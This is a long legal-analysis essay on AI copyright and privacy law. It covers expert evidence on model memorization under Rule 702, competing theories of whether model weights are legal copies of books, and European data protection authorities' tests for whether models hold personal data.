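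The weights matter even less to a separate claim about DBRX, a later series of Databricks models. In April, Breyer (2026) let this claim proceed in *Order Denying Motions to Dismiss and Strike*. According to the law blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, Databricks had objected that the authors accused it of copying their books only in the early development of DBRX, not its actual training. If the copying was limited to early development, the released models may encode none of the books, and a failed extraction would not count against the claim.

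### What Rule 702 requires of an extraction experiment

Rule 702 lets a qualified expert give an opinion if the side offering it shows that each of these statements is more likely than not true:

1. The expert's specialized knowledge will help the judge or jury understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact.
2. The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
3. The testimony is the product of reliable principles and methods.
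4. The opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

An amendment in December 2023 wrote the "more likely than not" standard into the rule and reworded the fourth requirement to focus on the opinion itself. An expert who uses a sound method to extract three passages of a novel may say that the weights encode those passages, but needs more evidence to say that the model memorized the whole novel.

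The first requirement should be easy to meet in this case, because a judge or jury could use an expert's help. Breyer's April order, for example, describes large language models as models "which are used to train artificial intelligence", but the models are the artificial intelligence that the companies trained.

To decide whether a method is reliable, judges often use factors that the Supreme Court listed in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* in 1993. The table applies them to extraction.

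| Daubert factor | What an extraction expert would need |
|---|---|
| Testing | A record of the exact model, prompts and selection rule, so that the other side can repeat the experiment, and trial runs on text the model is known to have memorized |
| Peer review and publication | Published research on the same procedure, not just on memorization in general |
| Known or potential error rate | Results for matched controls |
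| Standards for using the method | Written rules for choosing passages and counting matches, fixed before the test |
| General acceptance | Researchers who use the method to answer the same question |

An expert need not satisfy every factor. In *AI Takes the Stand*, the law firm Morvillo Abramowitz describes *United States v. Sterlingov*, a 2024 money laundering case in which the court admitted results from software that traces cryptocurrency payments, although nobody had compiled an error rate for it. Courts have also accepted software that identifies people from DNA samples, where experts could calculate error rates and compare its results with those of other programs. A court might therefore still allow testimony from an extraction expert who cannot certify an error rate for a single book, particularly if a second method gives the same answer.

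The testimony must also fit the question in the case. In *Memorandum Opinion*, Bibas (2023) listed fit alongside qualifications and reliability when he ruled on experts in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, an early copyright case over AI training. Reliable research can fail this requirement. Nicholas Carlini, who led the extraction experiment on Stable Diffusion, warns lawyers about this in *Privacy, Copyright and Generative Models*, an essay on his own papers. He explains that his team studies privacy, so it uses adversarial prompts to measure the worst case and reports lower bounds on memorization. An expert could cite such papers to show that models memorize, but not to estimate how much copyrighted text ordinary users receive.

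### The dispute over the expert's method

The defendants argue that the witness asked ChatGPT whether a model had memorized works and parroted its answers, the legal news service Mealey's reported on July 1 in *Witness's Reliance On AI Means He Can't Be An Expert* (2026). The plaintiff authors reply that he is an expert in training and using language models, and that using one for testing is no reason to exclude him. *Expert's LLM-As-Judge Methodology Easily Surpasses Admissibility Bar* (2026), which Mealey's published on August 18, reports that they consider the bar for admissibility low. That may be optimistic, because the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court whose rulings bind Breyer, held in *Engilis v. Monsanto* (2025) that Rule 702 creates no presumption in favor of admitting an expert.

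Neither Mealey's report describes the prompts, the scoring or any checks by human readers. The strength of the defendants' argument depends largely on what the expert asked ChatGPT to do. If he gave it a model's output and a page of the original and asked how closely they matched, he used it for a task that language models can do and people can check. If he asked it whether the model had memorized the book and reported its answer, the defendants have a strong argument, because ChatGPT cannot examine another model's weights by reading a few outputs.

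A short program can find every run of words that an output shares with a book, and it gives the same answer every time, so an expert does not need a language model to judge exact copying. MosaicML and Databricks also released the weights of their MPT and DBRX models, so experts for either side could calculate how likely the models are to generate passages from the authors' books, as Cooper and colleagues did with Llama. A language model is more useful for finding a paraphrased scene or an imitated voice, which a word search would miss.

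Courts have already ruled on several experts who used AI, and the rulings depended largely on whether the expert's opinion relied on unchecked AI output. In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools*, a 2025 case about a tool whose head came off its handle, an expert finished his report and then asked ChatGPT how best to attach the head. Winston & Strawn's *EDNY Allows Expert's Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design* notes that the court saw "little risk" that this had impaired his judgment. The Mosaic expert used a language model in the testing itself, so that ruling does little to help the authors.

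*In re Celsius Network*, a 2023 bankruptcy case, is closer to the Mosaic case. An expert used AI to produce a valuation report in 72 hours that would have taken a person more than 1,000 hours. The court excluded the report because it did not cite the facts behind its conclusions and the expert had not reviewed the source material. The court still let him testify, according to Morvillo Abramowitz. The Mosaic expert would be in a better position if he had compared the matches with the books himself.

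Courts have reached different outcomes in cases involving invented citations. In *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025), a Minnesota court excluded an expert on AI and misinformation whose declaration cited articles that AI had made up. The law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) describes another case, in which a court admitted an expert, Dr. Sawyer, even though he had failed to verify his sources, because he had otherwise used a reliable scientific method to form his opinions. That reasoning would not help an expert whose only method was to rely on the AI's answers.

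Disclosing the use of ChatGPT also matters. Willkie's *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions to Exclusion* (2025) describes a Utah case in which the plaintiff's side learned only at its own expert's deposition that he had used ChatGPT to generate his report, and then tried to replace him. ChatGPT's answers can change when OpenAI updates the model, so the other side needs the exact version, the prompts and every verdict it gave, including any the expert discarded.

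### How reliable language models are as judges of similarity

AI researchers routinely have one language model grade another's output, because human graders are slow and expensive. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80 percent of the time about which of two chatbot answers was better, about as often as people agreed with each other. But the grading models' verdicts sometimes changed when the researchers swapped the order of the answers, and the models tended to prefer longer answers. Newer models are much more capable, but choosing the better answer is a different task from deciding whether a text resembles a particular novel, so an expert would have to test the grading model on the second task.

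A high rate of agreement with human readers is not enough. If 95 of 100 outputs have nothing in common with the book, a judge that always answers "no match" will agree with a careful reader 95 percent of the time without finding a single match. The expert needs two separate figures, which people can supply by reading a random sample of outputs without knowing the judge's verdicts. With these figures, the expert can correct the result:

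true share of matches = (share the judge flags − f) ÷ (s − f)

Here s is the share of real matches that the judge flags, and f is the share of non-matches that it flags. If the judge flags 12 percent of a model's outputs and s is 90 percent, then about 11 percent of the outputs really match when f is 2 percent, but only 2.5 percent do when f is 10 percent. A court that doesn't know f can't tell which of these figures is right.

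The correction only turns the judge's verdicts into an estimate of what human readers would say. Even a perfect judge of similarity would not detect memorization, because two texts can be similar for other reasons, such as a shared genre or a prompt that supplied the plot. To rule these out, the expert would need to use the same judge to score outputs for matched control books that the model was not trained on. If the judge flags 12 percent of the outputs for the authors' books and 11 percent for the controls, there is little evidence of memorization.

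That comparison can go wrong if ChatGPT judges the two groups differently. Its training data may include a famous older novel but not a recent one used as a control. It might then flag an output because of a character's name, or report a match with a sentence it wrongly attributes to the book. The expert can reduce these problems by replacing the names, giving ChatGPT both texts in full and searching the book for every quotation ChatGPT relies on.

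Human experts on similarity also disagree, and judges often let them testify anyway. Loeb & Loeb's *Browne v. Donalds* (2026) describes a copyright case over a rhythm in which the court denied most motions to exclude experts, finding their accounts credible but conflicting. Lawyers can ask a musicologist under oath how he reached his conclusion, but a witness who used a language model to make the comparison can answer that question only if he has checked its work.

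### Memorizing a style and memorizing a text

According to Mealey's, the authors' expert says that the models memorize "styles and works". An expert can show that a model has memorized a work by pointing to a specific passage. A style is a pattern across many texts, such as a preference for short sentences or a certain kind of joke. A model that learns a style has generalized, which is not memorization under Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition. Copyright law protects what an author wrote but not a way of writing, so a new story in a novelist's style is not in itself infringement.

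The two claims also need different controls. For a claim that a model memorized a text, the best control is often a book by the same author that the model wasn't trained on, because it has much the same style but different words. Cooper and colleagues compared two books by Ta-Nehisi Coates and found that Llama 3.1 70B gave far higher probabilities to many passages of the older one. Style is a poor explanation for the difference, because the model could apply whatever it had learned of Coates's style to both books. The same control cannot test a claim about style, because both books share that style. For that claim, the expert needs a model that was never trained on the author's books.

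Retraining a model without particular books is usually too expensive, but it may be affordable here. MosaicML said in 2023 that training MPT-7B, which has about seven billion parameters, had taken nine and a half days and cost about $200,000. With the company's training records, an expert could retrain the model without the authors' books and ask both versions to write in each author's style. If readers found the imitations equally good, the retrained model must have learned the style elsewhere or taken it from the prompt. The retrained model would also be a better control for memorized text than a later book, because both versions could be tested on the same passages.

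An opinion about style could still matter for fair use. The authors contend that models trained on their books will replace human writers, a form of the market dilution theory that Judge Chhabria found promising in the Meta case. The technology trade association CCIA (2026) and two other groups reply, in a brief they have asked permission to file, that neither the Supreme Court nor the Ninth Circuit has treated new, non-infringing writing as relevant market harm. If Breyer agrees, the opinion about style may not fit any issue in the case, however reliable it is. If he accepts the theory, the authors will still need evidence that imitations of their style reduce their sales.

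Breyer can rule on the two parts of the opinion separately, or wait. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, Bibas granted only part of a motion against one expert and put off ruling on similarity experts until trial, because he had not relied on them for summary judgment. PayAuthors reports that the December hearing will cover both sides' summary judgment motions and motions to exclude two witnesses, Shawn Shan and Mark Seeley. It does not identify which of them gave the memorization opinion. The case has no trial date.

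### The dilution study that Judge Stein struck

In the fall of 2026, Judge Stein granted OpenAI's motion to strike evidence about market dilution from the New York litigation against the company, according to the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. The order struck a paper by Tuhin Chakrabarty and a supplemental report that another expert, Michael Lasinski, had based on it. The plaintiffs had decided not to oppose the motion, and the blog presents the short order as a result of that decision.

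An unopposed order of this kind is weak evidence of whether the study was reliable. It has no bearing on methods for detecting memorization, because the study concerned the market for books, not what the weights encode. The order may still affect the Mosaic case, since lawyers from the same firm have filed a notice about the disputed paper with Judge Breyer.

### Proposed Rule 707 on machine-generated evidence

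A party may also offer a machine's output without calling an expert. Under Rule 902(13), a written certificate can authenticate an electronic system's record without the scrutiny of the method that Rule 702 requires. In August 2025, the federal courts' Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules proposed a new Rule 707 to close this gap. Machine-generated evidence offered without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's four requirements if that rule would apply to the same evidence from a witness. The proposal exempts simple instruments such as mercury thermometers and electronic scales.

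Morvillo Abramowitz wrote that the committee would vote on May 7, 2026. Whatever the result, Rule 707 cannot apply to the December hearing. After the committee, a new rule needs approval from two more judicial bodies and the Supreme Court, and then Congress has time to block it. On the usual timetable, Rule 707 could take effect in December 2027 at the earliest. It would not cover the Mosaic expert in any case, because he is a witness and Rule 702 already applies to him.

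The proposed rule would cover some evidence from extraction tests but probably not all of it. Anyone who typed a prompt can testify about what appeared on the screen, so a transcript offered only to show the output would probably fall outside the rule. A ChatGPT output stating that two texts are too similar for coincidence would probably fall within it, because a person would have to qualify as an expert to give the same opinion. Token probabilities are harder to classify. They are the results of a calculation, but a jury will still need an expert to explain whether a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ for a passage is high or low.

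## Whether recoverable text is a legal copy

A court that accepts expert evidence that a model's weights encode a novel must still decide whether the weights are legally a copy of it. No American court has decided this, according to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026). American judges have rejected only the broader claim that a model is a "derivative work", or adaptation, of everything in its training data. Judge Chhabria called that claim "nonsensical" early in the Meta case. The Munich judges treated weights that contain lyrics as a copy. The English judge held that weights that store no photographs are not an infringing copy.

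If a model's weights are legally a copy of a novel, the developer needs a defense for having made the model, even if nobody ever prompts it for the text. Every download of an open-weight model also creates another copy, and a court could order the model destroyed.

Three hypothetical books help to compare the theories:

- **The on-request book.** The model produces it from a few opening words, as Llama 3.1 70B does with *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.
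- **The one-in-a-million book.** Given the preceding text, the model produces the next 50 tokens about once in a million attempts.
- **The hidden book.** No known method makes the model output it, but an expert can tell from the token probabilities that the weights encode it.

### The American definition of a copy

Section 101 of the Copyright Act of 1976 defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed by any method, including one invented later, and "from which the work can be perceived, reproduced, or otherwise communicated", directly or with a machine. A work is fixed if it is stable enough to be perceived, reproduced, or communicated "for a period of more than transitory duration".

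In 1908 the Supreme Court held that player-piano rolls did not infringe the copyright in the music, because people do not read them as they read sheet music. Congress changed the law the next year. The statutory definition of a copy now includes objects from which a work can be perceived with the aid of a machine, so a developer gains nothing by arguing that nobody can read a novel by looking at the weights.

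A disk holding a model's weights is a material object, and the weights stay the same until someone retrains the model. The dispute is over whether a novel is fixed in the weights, and how easily someone must be able to extract it for the weights to count as a copy.

Lemley and Cooper point out a flaw in the statute. Under its literal wording, a work is fixed only if someone embodied it "by or under the authority of the author", so a pirated book would not be a copy. Courts have ignored this phrase. Lemley and Cooper conclude that judges cannot rely on the definition's plain meaning and may need to consider policy and purpose. The flaw alone does not justify this conclusion, because judges can disregard the phrase and apply the rest of the definition. But the rest does not specify how reliably a machine must be able to retrieve the work, so it leaves the hard cases open.

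The US Copyright Office, which registers copyrights and advises Congress, addressed this question in its 2025 report on generative AI training, which does not bind the courts. According to Lemley and Cooper, the Office reasoned that weights are fixed in a tangible medium, so anything they contain is a fixed copy too. They object that the Office had no case to support this. Its reasoning establishes that weights are stable enough to count as fixed, but it assumes an answer to the harder question of what it takes for weights to contain a book. The Office also counted market dilution against fair use, which Lemley and Cooper consider contrary to existing case law.

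### A copy defined by what people can get from it

Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model is a copy of any work it has memorized. Their four-part definition of memorization doesn't require the whole work, only a substantial portion. They read the statute as defining a copy by its function. A Blu-ray disc of the film *Barbie* is a copy because a player can show the film from it, and so is a computer drive holding a smaller version in another format. On this reading, if a computer can generate a novel from a model's weights, the weights are a copy of the novel.

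"The Files are in the Computer" argues that training puts the text into the weights, so regurgitation is "a symptom of memorization in the model, not its cause". On this view, the prompt reveals a copy that the developer had already made.

Nobody can point to the weights that hold the novel, because each weight contributes to many different outputs. Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that the statute does not require a separate place for each work. They also argue that a copy can exist before anyone knows how to read it. For example, the papyrus scrolls buried by the eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 are too fragile to unroll, but they were already copies before researchers recently scanned them and read some of the text.

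Cooper and Grimmelmann also consider an objection based on section 503 of the Copyright Act, which allows courts to impound infringing copies and, separately, the molds, film negatives and other articles used to reproduce them. A model might count as one of those articles, a tool for making copies rather than a copy itself. They reply that the listed articles are also copies, since nobody could escape liability by selling the negative of a stolen photograph instead of the print.

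Under their theory, a model can contain a copy of a work without infringing its copyright. The work may be in the public domain, the developer may have a license, or the copying may be fair use. They consider fair use a better defense than denying that the model reproduces what it has memorized.

### What the person extracting the text contributes

*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) argues that a successful extraction does not by itself prove that the model holds a copy. The paper notes that opening a file in a PDF reader requires no knowledge of its contents, whereas extraction relies on prompts written by people who know what they are looking for. Researchers often take those prompts from the book they are trying to extract.

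Some argue that a model's weights are not necessarily a copy of a text just because the text can be recovered from them. They argue that an encrypted PDF contains all the information in the original but is not a copy if nobody has the key. They also note that researchers have used brain scans to reconstruct pictures people were looking at, which does not mean that those people's brains contain copies of the pictures.

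Lemley and Cooper reply that in the brain studies, a separate system trained on other images generates the picture and fills in what the scan leaves out. In an extraction test, the model being tested generates the text itself, and a sound procedure rules out the prompt as the source. The reply is convincing for the book produced on request, since a few opening words cannot supply 304 pages. The comparison with encryption also fails for that book, because the key is just its opening words, which anyone who knows how the book begins can enter.

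Haviv and colleagues' argument is stronger when the person extracting the text has to contribute more. Someone who generates a million different continuations, one of which matches the book, cannot easily pick it out without already having the book.

Developers emphasize the user's role in copying. In a 2008 case involving the cable company Cablevision, an appeals court held that when customers pressed "record" on a remote video recorder, the customers, not the company, made the recordings. That part of the ruling did not address whether the recordings were copies. It may help a developer sued over an output, but it probably helps less when the alleged copy is in the weights, because developers run the training that sets them.

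Lemley and Cooper mention that a court might still excuse the developer because nobody chose to memorize a particular book. But *Copyright's Jagged Frontier* (2026), by the law professor Matthew Sag, finds that in cases about outputs, courts really ask whether the copying was foreseeable and whether the company took reasonable precautions. If they ask the same about weights, developers who knew about memorization will struggle to use this defense. In a lawsuit over song lyrics, music publishers quote an internal Anthropic report as saying that models like Claude "memorize A LOT, like a LOT", according to Authors Alliance's *On Memorization* (2026).

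Haviv and colleagues want courts and researchers to examine outputs instead. They would ask whether an output resembles protected expression, whether the resemblance persists across different prompts, and whether it would arise without access to the original. They favor this partly because tests for memorization miss some infringement. A new picture of Super Mario can infringe even if it matches no training image. That is a good reason to examine outputs, but it does not show that the weights cannot also be a copy. Haviv and colleagues accept that some models do contain copies, such as a nearest-neighbor program, which stores its training examples as its parameters and compares each new item with them.

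### Perception in normal use

In his criticism of the Munich ruling against OpenAI, Wyczik proposes that a copy exists only if people can perceive the work through normal use of the medium. This test would keep the definition of a copy from covering everything from which a specialist could recover a work, although he concedes that it does not entirely solve the problem.

One difficulty is that the same weights can have several normal uses. A company may run them behind a filter that blocks copyrighted text and also offer them for download without the filter. The same weights would then be a copy in one setting but not in the other.

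The proposal, which concerns EU law, would also be hard to adopt in the United States. Lemley and Cooper note that American courts have generally refused to require that a copy communicate the work to anyone. Copyright protects unpublished letters, and an unauthorized copy can infringe even if nobody ever uses it.

### Copies that are straightforward to extract

Lemley and Cooper predict that American courts will find a copy in the weights only if the work is easy to extract. They compare models with more familiar software. Microsoft Word can produce any novel, but only if someone types it, so nobody would say that the program contains every novel. A computer's file system returns a stored novel to someone who enters little more than its name. Models fall between the two, and the answer depends on how much the user has to supply.

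*Harry Potter* in Llama 3.1 70B is close to a stored file, because the same short prompt and selection rule produce nearly the whole book every time. By contrast, when the researchers prompted the model with the opening sentences of *Sandman Slim*, it wrote a new story that mentioned some of the book's characters by name but did not reproduce its text. They conclude that, as far as current methods can determine, the weights contain no copy of that book in any meaningful legal sense.

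They find it harder to classify a passage that takes about 1,000 attempts to extract. They reason that if the matching output already exists in the weights, then so do the 999 outputs that didn't match, and by that logic a model would store more texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. They compare such a passage to a planet in *No Man's Sky*, a video game that generates each planet only when a player arrives. They think the model probably contains the ingredients of the book but not a copy of it.

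The article also contains the best objection to this argument. The memorized passage may have a probability of one in 1,000 while each alternative has a probability of one in 100 million. The model is then 100,000 times more likely to produce the real text than any given alternative, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that its weights hold only ingredients. Lemley and Cooper call their conclusion tentative.

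Whether extraction is straightforward also depends on the rule for choosing each token. Suppose two 50-token passages each have a probability of one in a million. In the first, every token has a probability of about 0.76. In the second, 47 tokens are nearly certain, but three have a probability of only 0.01 and each competes with a likelier token. Random sampling is equally unlikely to produce either passage. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, will produce the first passage every time but never the second. Lemley and Cooper accept such deterministic methods, so under their test only the first passage would probably count as a copy.

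### Why its own proponents dislike the test

Lemley and Cooper offer their test as a prediction of how courts will rule, and they find the result unsatisfying. Whether a model counts as a copy would depend on the model and the work, and the answer would change as extraction methods improve. A new method could turn a model into an infringing copy years after its release, even if nobody had changed the weights. Developers could not readily find out in advance which works to license, since testing takes so much computation. The researchers used more than a year of GPU time to test Llama models on about 0.1 percent of the books in Books3.

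A developer could also be liable for text that no user ever sees. Companies that release their weights would face more claims than companies that keep them private, because each download makes another copy. Lemley and Cooper, however, see no reason to treat open models as more harmful. Removing the work may be impossible without damaging the rest of the model.

Lemley and Cooper would prefer the law to depend on what models output. Congress could delete "reproduced" from the definition of a copy, so that an object would be a copy only if people can perceive the work from it or it communicates the work to them. Courts could partly achieve this by extending rulings that a streaming service makes no fixed copy when it buffers a few seconds of video. The comparison is strained, as the article partly admits, because weights last far longer than a buffer. Courts could also dismiss a copy that is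 hard to extract as too trivial to infringe, or treat it as fair use. Lemley and Cooper sympathize with the policy that Haviv and colleagues recommend, but doubt that it is current American law.

### Why "compression" does not settle the question

In the Anthropic case, a lawyer for the authors said their expert compared training to compressing a large file into a ZIP file and losing some of its contents. This is a poor example, because ZIP compression loses nothing. The lawyer concluded from this comparison that the model merely repeats its training data, so the use could not be transformative.

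Sag, in *The Fallacy of Compression*, accepts that training is compression in the computer scientist's sense, since a model learns a compact representation of its data that helps it make predictions. But he objects to comparing it with everyday formats such as MP3. MP3 software discards the same kinds of information from every song, by rules fixed in advance, whereas models memorize unevenly, and nobody can reliably predict which works a model will retain. Calling training "compression" therefore doesn't show how much of a particular book is in the weights.

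Lemley and Cooper answer that the weights do preserve the text of memorized works in detail, so a misleading comparison does not refute the technical claim. Both points are correct, because the success with *Harry Potter* and the failure with *Sandman Slim* are each evidence only about the book tested.

Sag argues that fair use depends on how much memorized text reaches users, but he does not offer a test for when weights are a copy. On his view, a memorized book would hardly matter to the fair use defense if users had a one-in-a-million chance of seeing its text, or if the text were hidden from them. Authors Alliance also argues that memorization alone should not defeat fair use. It points to rulings that allowed the copying of entire works, including Grateful Dead posters in a book of cultural history.

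### How the theories apply to the three books

None of these writers discusses a one-in-a-million book, so the table extends their reasoning.

| Theory | On-request book | One-in-a-million book | Hidden book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright Office, as Lemley and Cooper describe it | Copy | Copy, if the weights "contain" it | Copy, if the weights "contain" it |
| Cooper and Grimmelmann | Copy | Copy, once an expert rules out coincidence | Copy, if any method could reconstruct it |
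| Haviv and colleagues | Extraction alone is not proof, but easy retrieval helps | Not proved | Not proved |
| Wyczik | Copy, if normal use reveals it | No copy | No copy |
| Lemley and Cooper | Copy | Probably no copy, unless a deterministic method finds it | Probably no copy |

A model that reliably produces a whole novel from a short prompt is the easy case. A court would have to interpret the statute very narrowly to deny that people can reproduce the novel from the model's weights.

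The hidden book is a hard case even under Cooper and Grimmelmann's broad definition. An expert has to enter the complete text to calculate its probability. The result can prove that the weights encode the book, but the expert has confirmed a text they already had rather than reconstructing one from the model. Researchers could read the Vesuvius scrolls, by contrast, without already knowing the words. A claimant who has only probabilities could argue that someone may later find a way to extract the book, but would be asking the court to rely on a method that does not yet exist.

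The choice of legal theory matters most when a book has only a one-in-a-million chance of being recovered from the model. Even if experts agreed on every measurement, the court would still have to decide, as a matter of law, how much effort recovery can take for the text to still count as a copy.

### The researchers' interests

Lemley has represented the defendants in three of the cases his article discusses: the Meta and Anthropic lawsuits and *Andersen v. Stability AI*, which artists brought over Stable Diffusion. The article discloses this and adds that he had no clients as of July 2026. Its preferred rule would help AI companies, but its main finding, that some models contain copies, would not. Lemley also helped produce the evidence that Llama 3.1 70B, a model made by his former client Meta, has memorized *Harry Potter*.

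Cooper took a research post at Microsoft after finishing the essay with Grimmelmann but before its official publication, and has since moved to Yale. Microsoft is a defendant in The New York Times's lawsuit, which the essay discusses. Cooper and Grimmelmann also thank two people in Google DeepMind's legal department for extensive discussion. Either company is unlikely to have wanted the essay's conclusion that models are copies of what they memorize.

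Haviv and colleagues list research grants, including European Union funding, and disclose no work for litigants. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, the study that Cooper criticized for testing no unseen books, directly links its results to the lawsuits. As Authors Alliance points out, the study notes that the plaintiffs in the Meta and Anthropic cases lacked evidence that outputs reproduced their books, and it raises the question of whether such evidence could undermine fair use. Tuhin Chakrabarty, who co-wrote the study, also wrote the dilution paper that Judge Stein struck from the OpenAI case. A researcher may study a question because a court left it open, but that motive is a reason to check whether the method favors one answer.

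Few people write this literature, and a court should take that into account. Cooper is an author of the essay with Grimmelmann that the Munich judges relied on, the study of books in Llama, the proposed standard for extraction tests, and the article with Lemley, so these are not four independent opinions. They also sometimes disagree. The essay treats any memorized work as copied, while the article would exclude works that are hard to extract. A lawyer could use either one to cross-examine an expert who wrote the other.

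The researchers' personal interests matter less for the measurements than for the legal theories, because anyone with suitable hardware, including an expert hired by the other side, can download Llama 3.1 70B and repeat the *Harry Potter* experiment. Repeating it can't settle whether the weights are a "copy", which in the United States is a question of law for the judge. An expert who helped to define "memorized" may use the word on the witness stand as if it answered that question. The court can avoid relying on the word by asking for the prompt, the selection rule and the probability, and then applying the legal test itself.

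## Data protection authorities: when a model counts as holding personal data

Data protection regulators have to decide whether weights contain pieces of information much shorter than a novel or a song, such as a birth date, which takes up only a few tokens. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, even if it is already public. People can ask an organization for a copy of the data it holds about them, have mistakes corrected and, in some cases, have the data erased.

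If weights hold personal data, data protection rights such as erasure may apply to the model itself. Francis, Do and Gray point out in *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?* that blocking a chatbot's answers about someone might then fail to satisfy an erasure request. They add that the blocking filter must itself keep the person's details. A company that bought or licensed the model would take on the same duties as the buyer of a large database of personal information. If weights hold no personal data, a developer can meet such requests by changing its training data and filtering outputs.

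### Hamburg's argument from tokens

In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) argued that large language models store no personal data. Its *Discussion Paper* (2024) uses the example of a chatbot that writes "Mia Müller has lied" in German. The name does not appear in the model. The software builds it from the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the weights only make "ller" more likely than other tokens to follow "Mü". The EU's top court has treated IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data because they point to a particular person. HmbBfDI reasoned that word fragments and the statistical relationships between them do not identify anyone in this way.

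This argument would also imply that a text file containing "Mia Müller" holds no personal data. The file stores her name as a series of numbers, one for each letter, and the whole sequence identifies her even though no single letter does. For a model, the equivalent question is whether the weights make details about her highly probable once someone enters her name. HmbBfDI described weights as capturing general patterns, which is true of most of what a model learns, but the measurements of books in Llama 3.1 70B show that weights can also encode specific texts.

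HmbBfDI also rejected a comparison with encryption, because no key can restore the whole training collection. But learning one fact about one person does not require the whole collection. The Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) took a middle position, arguing that a model contains only the few personal details it memorized because they occurred often in training, and that the prompt is the key to them.

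HmbBfDI's argument about effort is more substantial. EU case law disregards ways of identifying someone that are illegal or take disproportionate time, cost and labor. HmbBfDI thought that extraction attacks might be illegal and also take disproportionate effort. One research team had reported spending only $200 on an attack, but HmbBfDI replied that this paid for 25 million queries and left out the experts' time and the comparison of the results with nine terabytes of text. Researchers need that comparison to study everything a model might reveal, but a person who asks about herself can do without it because she already knows the answer.

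Under HmbBfDI's approach, people could demand access, correction and erasure for a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not for the model. A company could also lawfully use a model that someone else had trained unlawfully. Denmark's authority had also assumed in 2023 that a model is not itself personal data. In October 2024, the authority in Baden-Württemberg was more cautious. According to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*, the authority noted that numerically coded data may identify people, so providers must assess what others can obtain from the output.

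HmbBfDI may since have abandoned its position. The legal scholar Pesch (2025) reports, citing two independent sources, that the authority expressly did so at a hearing in Cologne over Meta's plan to train AI on its users' data. The Cologne court allowed the training in May 2025.

### The European Data Protection Board's test

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national authorities, rejected the view that models are always anonymous. EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), adopted on December 17, 2024 at the Irish authority's request, accepts that training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. For a model trained on personal data to count as anonymous, both of these must be "insignificant" for every person in the training data:

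1. the likelihood that someone extracts that person's data directly from the model, including by methods that only give a probable answer;
2. the likelihood that someone obtains it through queries, on purpose or by accident.

Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get personal data from a model. They look at the cost and time involved, the available technology, any additional information an attacker might have, and who can access the model, including unauthorized people. A model that anyone can download therefore needs more testing than one that only a company's employees can use. Output filters may make queries less likely to produce personal data, but they don't make it less likely that someone who has the weights will extract it directly. If a developer designs a model to provide personal data from its training, for example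 by imitating a particular person's voice, the model cannot be anonymous.

The EDPB expects developers to test models for regurgitation and for resistance to attacks such as membership inference and attribute inference (attempts to fill in a missing fact about someone). It warns that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested.

The organization that decides why and how to process the data, which the GDPR calls the controller, has to supply the evidence. For a new model this is usually the developer. Its file should ideally contain:

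- any data protection impact assessment, or the reasons for not doing one
- the data protection officer's advice
- the measures taken for each source of training data, and the attacks they are meant to prevent
- the ratio of training data to parameters, with an analysis of its effect
- estimates of the likelihood of re-identification
- test reports stating who tested the model, when, how and with what results
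- the information given to companies that use the model about any remaining risks

The ratio of training data to parameters is weak evidence that a model is anonymous, because personal facts take up so little space. A date within a given century takes about 15 bits to store, so the birth dates of eight billion people, without their names, would take about 120 billion bits. That is less than half the estimated capacity of Llama 3.1 70B.

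Testing a sample of people cannot prove much about every person in the training data. Suppose an auditor tests 3,000 people chosen at random from that data, using a method that never misses anything, and extracts no one's data. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the true share of people whose data can be extracted could still be as high as 0.1 percent. If the training data covers ten million people, that is up to 10,000 people.

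A developer can get a guarantee that does not depend on searching by using differential privacy, a training method that adds noise to limit the effect of each record on the weights. In its simplest form, it guarantees that

P(a result | trained with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(the same result | trained without it)

The developer chooses ε, and a smaller value gives stronger protection. If a model trained without a woman's record would guess her birth date correctly once in 1,000 attempts, then with ε = 1 a model trained with the record can guess it correctly at most about once in 370. With ε = 8, the formula gives no useful limit. The guarantee also weakens when the same fact appears in many records, as a well-known person's birth date does. The EDPB regards such techniques as crucial but treats no single measure as conclusive.

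### CNIL's guidance and the PANAME project

France's data protection authority, CNIL, turned the opinion into a procedure for developers. It published the French version on July 22, 2025, according to Bouguettaya's *France*. The English page, *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR*, is dated January 5, 2026.

The developer first looks for signs that the model may have memorized personal data. These include names or exact birth dates in the training data, unusual or duplicated records, a large number of parameters for the amount of data, and a model that generates content similar to what it was trained on. In most cases the developer must then attack its own model, starting with the easiest methods. Neither the absence of these signs nor a quick test that extracts nothing rules out memorization.

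CNIL gives the example of a hospital that trains a language model on public text and then on medical reports with the patients' names removed. Simple queries to the model extract personal data that came from the public text, but none from the reports. If the hospital stops testing there, it must assume that the patient data is just as easy to extract. To treat the risk to patients as lower, it must test stronger attacks and document the results.

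A model that fails the test may still be part of a system whose use falls outside the GDPR, if users cannot access the weights and the outputs reveal no personal data. CNIL requires attack tests on the system in every such case. The model itself remains subject to the GDPR, so a company that copies the weights out of the system can no longer rely on this exclusion.

CNIL also deals with a problem that Lemley and Cooper raised in copyright law, where a new extraction method could turn an old model into an infringing copy. If someone extracts personal data from a model previously considered anonymous by its developer, the developer may have to report a data breach within 72 hours. The developer may escape liability if its analysis was sound, the new method was unforeseeable and it reacted properly. In serious cases, CNIL may require the developer to retrain or withdraw the model.

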